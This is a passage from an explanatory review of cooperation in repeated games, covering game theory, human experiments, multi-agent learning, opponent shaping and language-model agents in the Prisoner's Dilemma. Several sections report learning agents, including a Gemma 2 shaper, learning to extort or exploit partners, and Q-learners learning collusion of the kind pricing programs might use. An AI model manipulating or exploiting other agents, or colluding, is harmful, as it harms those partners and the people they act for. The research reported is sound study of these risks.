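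The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones, and the economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Mutual defection in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An unequal pattern can also be an equilibrium, such as one in which both agents cooperate for two rounds, B alone defects in the third, and the cycle repeats. A averages 4/3 per round and B averages 7/3. If both agents would defect forever after any departure from the pattern, a patient A will accept it, because 4/3 is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it happens or that it is fair.

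Conitzer and Oesterheld add that repetition does not help in a situation that arises only once, such as a nuclear war. They also describe simulations in which agents on a social network could hear from their neighbours that another agent had defected. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all of the agents to none.

### Axelrod's tournaments

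With so many equilibria, an agent that doesn't know its partner's strategy cannot calculate a single best strategy of its own. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod looked for strategies that do well against many different partners. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and 14 did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random. The program with the highest total score won.

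The winner was tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, some from readers of home computer magazines, and tit for tat won again. This time he had set the continuation probability at 0.99654, so the entrants could not plan around a known last round.

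Tit for tat never outscores a partner, because it never defects first and never defects more often than its partner does. It succeeded by building up long runs of mutual cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs got stuck in mutual defection. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and it is simple enough for other programs to recognise.

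Tit for tat's victory also depended on the other entrants. Consider a ten-round tournament with the running example's payoffs and three entries: tit for tat, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each program plays the other two and a copy of itself. The defector wins with 52 points, ahead of tit for tat with 49 and the cooperator with 40, because it scores 30 points against the cooperator. If a second tit for tat enters, each of the two scores 69 and the defector scores 64.

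Tit for tat has a theoretical weakness too. Two agents who both play it are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Suppose A defects once. Under tit for tat, B defects in the next round while A returns to cooperating, and they keep alternating from then on. B would get 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an expected total of 3/(1 − δ²). By forgiving A, B would get 2 in every round, an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). This is more whenever δ is above 1/2, so B's threat to retaliate is not credible.

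### Mistakes and forgiveness

This weakness matters when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake, which may lead them into mutual defection. Even if mistakes are very rare, the players average only 1.5 per round over a long game, the same as if both chose by tossing coins.

A player of generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the feud, but if it forgives too often, its partner can gain by defecting. In the running example, a partner that defects once gains 1 immediately. If the generous player forgives with probability *q*, the partner can expect to lose 2(1 − *q*) in the next round. Assuming the game is almost certain to continue, the loss is at least as large as the gain if *q* is at most 1/2.

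Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes generous tit for tat and then win-stay, lose-shift as the "champions" that followed tit for tat. But in the running example, win-stay, lose-shift punishes too lightly to deter defection. A player that defects against it gets 3 in that round and 1 in the next, instead of 2 in each. The total is the same, but the defector gains by getting more of it early.

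### Zero-determinant strategies

All these strategies seemed to confirm that nobody could exploit a sensible partner for long. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that this was wrong. They considered strategies that look only at the previous round and assign a probability of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. By choosing these probabilities in the right way, a player X can force the long-run average payoffs *s*X and *s*Y to satisfy

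α*s*X + β*s*Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does. X picks the constants α, β and γ, within certain bounds. The name "zero-determinant" comes from the proof, in which X's choice makes a determinant in the formula for the payoffs equal to zero.

X can use this to extort. Suppose that in the running example X cooperates with probability 0.8 after Y has cooperated, and never after Y has defected. If Y cooperates in a fraction *y* of all rounds, X cooperates in a fraction 0.8*y*. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so each player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the other's rate of cooperation, minus its own:

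- *s*X = 1 + 2*y* − 0.8*y* = 1 + 1.2*y*
- *s*Y = 1 + 1.6*y* − *y* = 1 + 0.6*y*

Therefore *s*X − 1 = 2(*s*Y − 1), so X's gain over mutual defection is twice Y's. If Y refuses to cooperate, both get 1. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y 1.6 and X 2.2, more than X would get from mutual cooperation.

X can also fix Y's average payoff. If X cooperates with probability 3/4 after Y has cooperated and 1/4 after Y has defected, each act of cooperation lowers Y's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by 1 on average in the next, so Y averages 1.5 per round whatever it does.

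Extortion works only on partners who give in. Two extortioners who meet soon stop cooperating and get 1 each, so the strategy does badly once it becomes common. *The Art of War* cites work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution, though they can succeed if they recognise their opponents. People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. When the game was long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

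### Evolution

A strategy's success depends on how common the other strategies are, which changes if successful strategies spread. The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics. In its simplest form, a strategy's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff.

In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors with δ = 3/4, pairs play four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 8 each, and two defectors get 4 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player gets 3 and the defector gets 6. If half the population plays tit for tat, those players average 5.5 and the defectors average 5, for an overall average of 5.25. The share of tit-for-tat players then grows from 0.5 to 0.5 × 5.5/5.25, or about 0.524. If their share starts at 0.2, they average 4 and the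 defectors average 4.4, so their share shrinks to about 0.185.

Tit for tat takes over if more than a third of players start out using it, and defection takes over if fewer do. For other values of δ the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, which is one ninth when δ is 0.9. As in the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate.

Even a population made up entirely of tit-for-tat players can become vulnerable to defectors. If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators do just as well as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* notes that evolution can follow complicated paths when a game has several equilibria, or when a different strategy would do equally well.

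In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak reviewed five ways natural selection can favour cooperation. Each requires *b*/*c*, the ratio of benefit to cost in the donation game, to be large enough. This ratio is 2 in the running example.

| Rule | *b*/*c* must exceed | Condition in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: agents help relatives | 1/*r*, where *r* is relatedness | *r* above 1/2, slightly more than between siblings |
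| Direct reciprocity: agents return what a partner did to them | 1/δ | δ above 1/2 |
| Indirect reciprocity: agents treat partners according to what they did to others | 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* above 1/2 |
| Network reciprocity: agents deal only with neighbours | *k*, the average number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours |
| Group selection: groups of cooperators grow and split faster | 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | More groups than members per group |

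The condition for direct reciprocity is the same as for grim trigger. The rules come from separate simplified models, and some of their assumptions are strong. For example, the network rule assumes that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces.

### Reputation

Indirect reciprocity matters most in large groups, where agents rarely meet the same partner twice. Suppose a community cooperates with everyone except known defectors. A cooperator gets 2 − 1 = 1 more per meeting than it would under mutual defection. A defector gets 2 more whenever its partner does not know its reputation, or 2(1 − *q*) on average. A cooperator does better than a defector if *q* is above 1/2, as in the table.

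This calculation assumes that a reputation distinguishes cheats from those who punish them. If agents see only a partner's last action, they may not be able to tell the two apart. Suppose B defects on everyone, so A defects when they meet, as the community expects. When C later meets A, C sees only that A defected and may refuse to cooperate. A would have done better to cooperate with B, giving up 1 to keep a clean record and avoid losing 2 later. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody punishes B. C therefore needs to know who A's partner was and what that partner had done before.

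Tewolde and colleagues explain that such information also helps expose second-order free riders, agents who cooperate with everyone but leave punishment to others. Researchers disagree on how far back a record should go, and people seem to judge mostly by the partner's own actions. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise stresses that how much cooperation is possible in a large population depends on what its members can learn about one another.

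In theory, a small group can sustain cooperation without any records of past behavior. The economist Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that cooperation can be an equilibrium among anonymous strangers if everyone who suffers a defection defects from then on. A single defection then spreads through the group until it comes back to the agent who started it, and fear of this keeps everyone cooperating.

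### People in repeated dilemmas

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested Kandori's idea on students. Their payoffs, in cents, were ten times those of the running example, and the continuation probability was 0.9. They calculated that fear of contagion could sustain cooperation under these conditions in groups of up to 30. In groups of 14, some students kept the same partner for a whole repeated game, and others got a new random partner after every round.

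The two groups cooperated about equally often at the start. With fixed partners, cooperation rose from 46 per cent of choices in the first half of a session to 63 per cent in the second. With random partners, it fell from 10.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Groups of six with random partners did no better. Telling students what their new partner had done in the previous round didn't help much, and cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. When Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperative group from fixed to random partners, cooperation collapsed at once. People may therefore never reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

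Repeated play with the same partner does not always lead to cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. Students kept the same partner for all rounds of a game and got a new one for the next game. If one student defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator 12. If both defected, each got 25. The payoff for mutual cooperation and the probability of another round varied between sessions. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all games.

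| Points each for mutual cooperation | δ needed for a cooperative equilibrium | Cooperation when δ = 1/2 | Cooperation when δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Only the 10 per cent condition falls short of the required δ. There, cooperation fell from 29 per cent to about 6 per cent as players gained experience. But cooperation was also rare in two of the five conditions where it could have been an equilibrium.

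The difference seems to depend on how risky it is to cooperate with a partner who may defect. A student who is unsure whether the partner will play grim trigger or always defect should cooperate only if grim trigger is likely enough. In the running example, the required probability is (1 − δ)/δ, the same threshold that separates the two outcomes under replicator dynamics. It falls below one half when δ is above 2/3. Cooperation is then "risk dominant", meaning it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to follow either strategy. In the 2011 experiment, cooperation rose with experience from 47 to 71 per cent where it was risk dominant, and fell from 31 to 22 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant.

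Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found the same pattern in data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worth the risk even for people who thought their partner would probably defect. Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and they cooperated more after a long game than after a short one. Early experiments had found that δ had little effect, probably because participants played only one repeated game in each condition and had no chance to learn.

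Cooperation depends on both the number of rounds and whether players know which round will be the last. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games with a random end to games of the same expected length with a known end, and found more cooperation when the end was random. A later experiment with public goods games, cited in the survey, found no such difference in average contributions, although contributions dropped more sharply towards a known end.

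The survey also estimates which strategies people use. In one experiment with the same relative payoffs as the running example and a continuation probability of 3/4, about 40 per cent of the play fitted tit for tat, 30 per cent constant defection, 21 per cent grim trigger and 9 per cent suspicious tit for tat, which starts by defecting. None fitted unconditional cooperation, so most people who cooperated were ready to retaliate. Earlier language models were more forgiving than people, according to research cited by Tewolde and colleagues.

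## Why do learning programs end up defecting, and what changes that?

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but programs that learn by trial and error still have to find a cooperative equilibrium, and the simplest ones move away from it. Suppose agents A and B play the running example once, cooperating with probabilities *p* and *q*. Cooperating costs A 1, and B's cooperation brings A 2, so A's expected payoff is

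1 + 2*q* − *p*.

Many learning programs change their strategy in small steps, each in the direction that raises their own payoff. A controls only *p*, its probability of cooperating, and raising *p* always lowers A's payoff, so each step lowers *p*. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, where each expects a payoff of 1.5, and both drop to 0.4. A's own step raises its payoff by 0.1, but B's step lowers A's payoff by 0.2, leaving A with 1.4. Both continue until neither cooperates and each gets 1.

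In independent learning, each program treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings, so researchers call it a naive learner. Giving the programs a memory doesn't solve the problem of defection. A program that remembers earlier rounds could learn tit for tat, but it benefits from returning cooperation only if its partner's behaviour depends on the program's earlier moves. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so cooperating with it now doesn't make it more likely to cooperate later. Both programs therefore start by learning to defect, and once both always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

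*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested Q-learning programs in the repeated game. All of them learned the best reply to tit for tat, which for a patient agent is to cooperate. They had much more trouble against another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. The most successful programs used a longer record of past moves, stored what they learned in a table instead of a neural network, and spent longer trying out different actions.

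Independent learners do sometimes learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner that remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, if its initial estimates of the value of cooperating are optimistic enough. While both copies defect, their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards the true value of mutual defection. When it drops below their estimate for cooperating, both copies switch to cooperation in the same round. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until they learn that defecting after mutual cooperation is worth less than continuing to cooperate.

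This proof relies on the two players changing together, as copies do. It also requires δ to be greater than *g*, the relative gain from defecting that sets the threshold for grim trigger. In the running example *g* is 1, so no δ is large enough, but if *g* were 1/2, any δ above 1/2 would be. Bertrand and colleagues observed similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks and call it collusion, because pricing programs might learn to keep prices high in the same way.

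### When cooperation is a course of behaviour

Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes a single move, but a fishing fleet that wants to conserve fish has to limit its catch for years, which may be harder to learn than overfishing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied such problems in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using stochastic games in which strategies made up of many actions count as cooperation or defection.

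To test whether a game is a social dilemma, they trained some programs in conditions that encouraged cooperation and others in conditions that encouraged defection. They then paired the programs in every combination and entered the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, than cooperating alone, and than exploiting and being exploited equally often. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (a lone defector gets more than mutual cooperators do) or fear (mutual defectors get more than a lone cooperator does). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear.

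In the Gathering game, two programs collect apples worth 1 each. Either program can fire a beam, and a program hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns nothing directly, but it can let the shooter take all the apples while its rival is away. After 40 million training steps, programs fired often when apples grew back slowly and hits removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

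In the Wolfpack game, two wolves chase their prey. When either catches it, each wolf within a certain distance of the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the reward distance was longer. Some pairs met first and then looked for the prey. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

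Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made programs more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn, which a payoff table leaves out. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks could learn the harder behaviour, whether it was cooperative or not.

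Programs that gave more weight to future payoffs defected more in both games. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time now but brings more apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. In the theory of repeated games, patience helps cooperation, but it discourages defection only if an agent has learned that others will retaliate. The networks in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

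### Rewarding fairness

One way to change what programs learn is to change their reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a model of fairness that economists had developed to explain why people in experiments often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. If *N* agents receive payoffs *r*₁ to *r*N, the model replaces agent *i*'s payoff with

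*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The α term lowers the agent's payoff when others have more, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term lowers it when the agent has more than others, which they compare to guilt.

In the running example, a lone defector is ahead by 3, so its payoff becomes 3 − 3β. If β is above 1/3, this is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. A lone cooperator is behind by 3, so its payoff falls from 0 to −3α, and defecting remains the best reply to a defector. With enough guilt, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a kind of stag hunt.

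In longer games, agents may earn similar amounts but at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals, in which older rewards gradually count for less. They tested five agents at a time in two games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply, and an agent that cleans up the waste has less time to collect apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have picked clean. In both games, an agent can fine another by hitting it with a beam.

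| Change to the reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents fail to cooperate | Agents fail to cooperate |
| Guilt | More cooperation, if enough agents have it | A small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | A large improvement, even if only one agent in five has it |

Hughes and colleagues think these changes work by giving an early warning. A selfish agent in Harvest gets its apples immediately but suffers from the shortage much later, so it has difficulty learning that taking too many apples causes the shortage. Guilt lowers its reward as soon as it gets ahead, and envy leads other agents to fine it around the time it takes too much.

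This approach works best if one developer controls the whole group. When guilt leads an agent to clean the water, agents without guilt benefit too, so each principal might prefer to leave the cleaning to other people's agents. The method also let every agent see the others' running totals, which rival companies might not disclose.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may cooperate only because they have become used to one another's habits. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released tests for this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios that place trained agents in unfamiliar social situations. After a developer trains a group of agents in a game, evaluators mix members of the group with agents from a separate background population and measure the average payoff of the developer's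 agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that without such a test, researchers could mistake agents' growing adjustment to one another for better social skills.

Researchers later ran a contest based on Melting Pot and put the scores on a common scale. An entry scored above 1 if it beat the best of a set of reference agents and below 0 if it did worse than the worst. But a high average payoff does not always mean that a group cooperated well, since agents can also earn a lot by exploiting their new partners. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore estimated a profile of each entry's abilities by combining the contest scores with ratings of the cooperative abilities each scenario required.

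### Taking the other agent's learning into account

A selfish learning program may cooperate without any change to its rewards if it accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA.

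Let *a* be a number that determines A's strategy and *b* one that determines B's, and let *V*A and *V*B be the payoffs they expect over the whole repeated game. A naive learner changes *a* in the direction that raises *V*A(*a*, *b*), as if *b* will stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

*V*A(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), where Δ*b* = η × ∂*V*B/∂*b*.

Here Δ*b* is the step that B is about to take if it is a naive learner, and η is the size of B's steps. For small steps, A's objective is approximately

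*V*A(*a*, *b*) + Δ*b* × ∂*V*A/∂*b*.

The second part is the effect of B's next step on A's payoff. To find out how to change *a*, LOLA takes the derivative of this expression but ignores the effect of *a* on ∂*V*A/∂*b*. The direction of A's step is then

∂*V*A/∂*a* + η × ∂*V*A/∂*b* × ∂²*V*B/∂*a*∂*b*.

A naive learner would use only the first term. The second multiplies A's gain from a change in B's strategy by the effect of A's strategy on that change. In practice a strategy consists of many numbers, so the derivatives become vectors and matrices.

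If the agents play only one round, the second term is zero, because *p* does not affect B's incentive to lower *q*, and LOLA agents defect like any others. In a repeated game, A can affect B's incentives by reciprocating. Suppose B cooperates with probability *q* in every round, while A cooperates with probability *r* after B has cooperated and never after B has defected. Over a long game, the average payoffs are

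- *V*A = 1 + 2*q* − *rq*
- *V*B = 1 + 2*rq* − *q*

A naive learner in A's position would reduce *r*, since returning cooperation costs it *q* for each unit of *r*. But B learns to cooperate more only if *r* is above 1/2. LOLA takes this into account by adding η × (2 − *r*) × 2, so A's incentive to increase *r* becomes

−*q* + 2η(2 − *r*).

If *q* and *r* are both 1/2 and η is 1/2, this equals 1. A therefore starts returning more of B's cooperation, and B learns to cooperate more. Eventually B always cooperates and *r* reaches 1, which amounts to tit for tat. With η = 0.4, however, *r* would settle at 0.75. B would still always cooperate, but A would get 2.25 and B only 1.5. So the same rule can lead a selfish agent to cooperate fully or to extort its partner, depending on η.

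### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.96. Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each payoff was 3 lower than in the running example, so the averages below have 3 added to match. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94. The LOLA agents' strategies were consistent with tit for tat in 81 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent for naive learners. When agents had to estimate the derivatives from games they had played, LOLA agents still averaged 1.83.

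Another experiment compared what agents earned with different learning rules. Second-order LOLA assumes that the partner is itself a LOLA agent.

| A's learning rule | B's learning rule | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | 1.83 | 1.86 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its partner uses naive learning or LOLA. If its partner uses LOLA, the agent gains nothing by switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA. Foerster and colleagues did not test whether an adversary using other methods could exploit LOLA, though they expected that one might.

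Naive learners and LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read the numbers inside the other agent's neural network, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer its strategy from its behaviour.

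LOLA needs to know how its partner learns, its derivatives are hard to estimate reliably, and it looks only a short way ahead. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes this as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Such behaviour can push agents away from a stable solution they have already reached.

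*LOQA* (2024) describes later methods that dealt with some of these problems. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) combined LOLA with a more cautious rule and proved that the combined method converges under certain conditions. *COLA* addressed the mistaken assumption about the partner. But these methods still required agents to calculate how another agent's learning would respond, which is difficult if the other agent is someone else's large program.

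### Learning from long experience

A program can also watch its partner over many games to discover how the partner learns. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, which treats the partner's learning as part of a longer game. The partner updates its strategy after each game or batch of games, while the M-FOS agent tries to maximise its total payoff across many updates. The agent can learn by trial and error that treating the partner well or badly in one game affects what the partner does in later ones.

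Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that the older M-FOS method assigned credit incorrectly. Learning programs usually play many games in parallel and then update their strategy once. In a batch of 100 games, one action may account for about a hundredth of the partner's update, but that update affects all 100 games in the next batch. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current game and so missed much of this influence. Their method, COALA-PG, counts the later payoffs from every game in the batch. It doesn't need LOLA's complicated derivatives or access to the partner's code.

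They also explained why opponent shaping can produce cooperation. A learning-aware agent, one that takes its partner's learning into account, learned to extort naive learners, much as Press and Dyson's strategies do, even if it started out always defecting. But when two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became cooperative, because an extortionate strategy makes it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate more and both agents responded to that incentive.

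Cooperation depended on the mix of partners during training. Groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Naive learners change their strategies within the period that a learning-aware agent observes, so the agent can learn that its behaviour influences others. It learns to extort the naive learners, and playing against other learning-aware agents then turns this extortion into cooperation.

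This also explains why two LOLA agents cooperate if each looks a few learning steps ahead but do badly if they look many steps ahead. Each agent models its partner as a naive learner, which still resembles the real partner when the look-ahead is short. When the look-ahead is long, each agent acts on the prediction that the naive learner will eventually give in, so the two try to extort each other.

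COALA-PG also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup, adapted from Melting Pot, in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained with older methods. They took advantage of naive partners, who did more of the cleaning. Those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the older methods, because there was less fighting and the water was cleaner.

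### Adapting within a single game

By 2026 researchers had found a simpler way to get the same result. Large language models and similar systems can learn in context, which means they adapt to what they have just seen without any change to their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used small models of this general type that could base each move on the whole history of a game. The models played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a partner that followed a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The models were not told which kind of partner they faced.

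The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under two methods of independent learning, in which each agent tried to increase its own payoff. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed-strategy partners, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when told at the start who their partner was, since they no longer needed to work this out from its behaviour.

Further experiments traced how this happened:

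1. An agent that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. Weis and colleagues then stopped this agent's training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
3. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation, first within each game and then in their trained strategies.

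Each agent therefore plays both roles that Meulemans and colleagues had given to separate agents. It adapts quickly during a game, as a naive learner would, and learns slowly over many games how to influence partners that adapt. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the need for LOLA's special derivatives and for separate naive and learning-aware agents. Weis and colleagues suggest that large models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since developers already train them on varied tasks and behaviour. They did not test such models, and the random strategies they used were much simpler than the partners a deployed agent would meet.

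### Does shaping lead to exploitation?

Methods that help an agent influence others for its own benefit may simply make it better at exploiting them. Extortion appears in most of the experiments above, and the clearest warning comes from language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets close to 4 per round, mutual defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets close to 0.

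Two naive learners ended up defecting and got 1 each per round. In other runs, a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game was paired with a shaper, which updated only after every five games and saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, though the partner would have got at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut back its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. It was similarly successful against partners that started with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of cooperating. A program that saw the same count but trained in the ordinary way did not achieve these results.

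Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt, where exploiting a partner brings no advantage. Both consistently learned to hunt stag with a shaper, whereas 90 per cent of runs without one ended with both hunting hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. The partner's payoff then averaged 2.86. They also considered having the shaper weight both agents' payoffs equally, but this created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

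These experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they do not contradict the finding that agents with equal abilities can learn to cooperate. They suggest that the outcome depends on whether the partner can influence the shaper in return. If every developer used shaping methods, their agents might do better than naive learners would. But a developer that adopts these methods first can profit at the expense of the rest, and until the others adopt them too, agents that keep learning from their dealings with strangers are open to exploitation.

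Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which could only choose between two actions. Larger models might resist this kind of manipulation or be better at it, and agents that can talk have other ways to influence one another. Developers could protect an agent from the form of shaping in these experiments by freezing its parameters after release. But in Weis and colleagues' experiment, a new agent learned to extort one whose parameters were also frozen, because that agent still adapted during each game, as language-model agents do.

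## Do language-model agents cooperate without special rules?

Unlike the learning programs described so far, which trained on the games they played, language-model agents usually finish training before they play. In a typical experiment, researchers describe the rules and payoffs in a written prompt, ask the model for a move, and add the result to the next prompt. The model can adapt to its partner only by reading these earlier results. The agents have no contract, mediator or court to rely on, although some experiments let them talk.

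Cooperation varies with the model's generation, the game and the prompt's wording. Many early chatbots cooperated readily, while the first reasoning models cooperated much less. Some models from 2026 contribute to a common pool even when nobody benefits.

### Chatbots in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired five models from 2022 and 2023 with one another and with simple programs in ten-round games. The first version, released in 2023, covered three models and 1,224 games, 63 of them from the Prisoner's Dilemma family. The models chose between two arbitrary letters so that words such as "cooperate" could not influence their choices.

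In the main Prisoner's Dilemma, players scored 8 each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. It cooperated again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

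GPT-4's harshness was a good strategy for a selfish agent, because defecting against this partner earned 10 points a round and cooperating would have earned 8. The models also knew how long the game would last, so two players who reason backwards from the last round would defect throughout. But the same behaviour would work badly for GPT-4 in a long relationship with a partner that reciprocates.

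GPT-4 did worse in a game where players needed a convention for coordinating their choices. Both players earned points only if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, while GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round on. GPT-4 made better choices when it was asked for this prediction before making its own move.

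Other models of the period were more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each level of hostility. Llama 2 almost always defected against hostile partners, but shifted towards unconditional cooperation when the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds even with hostile partners. Fontana and colleagues judged both models more cooperative than the people in earlier experiments. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with partners that always cooperated, but otherwise did so in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds.

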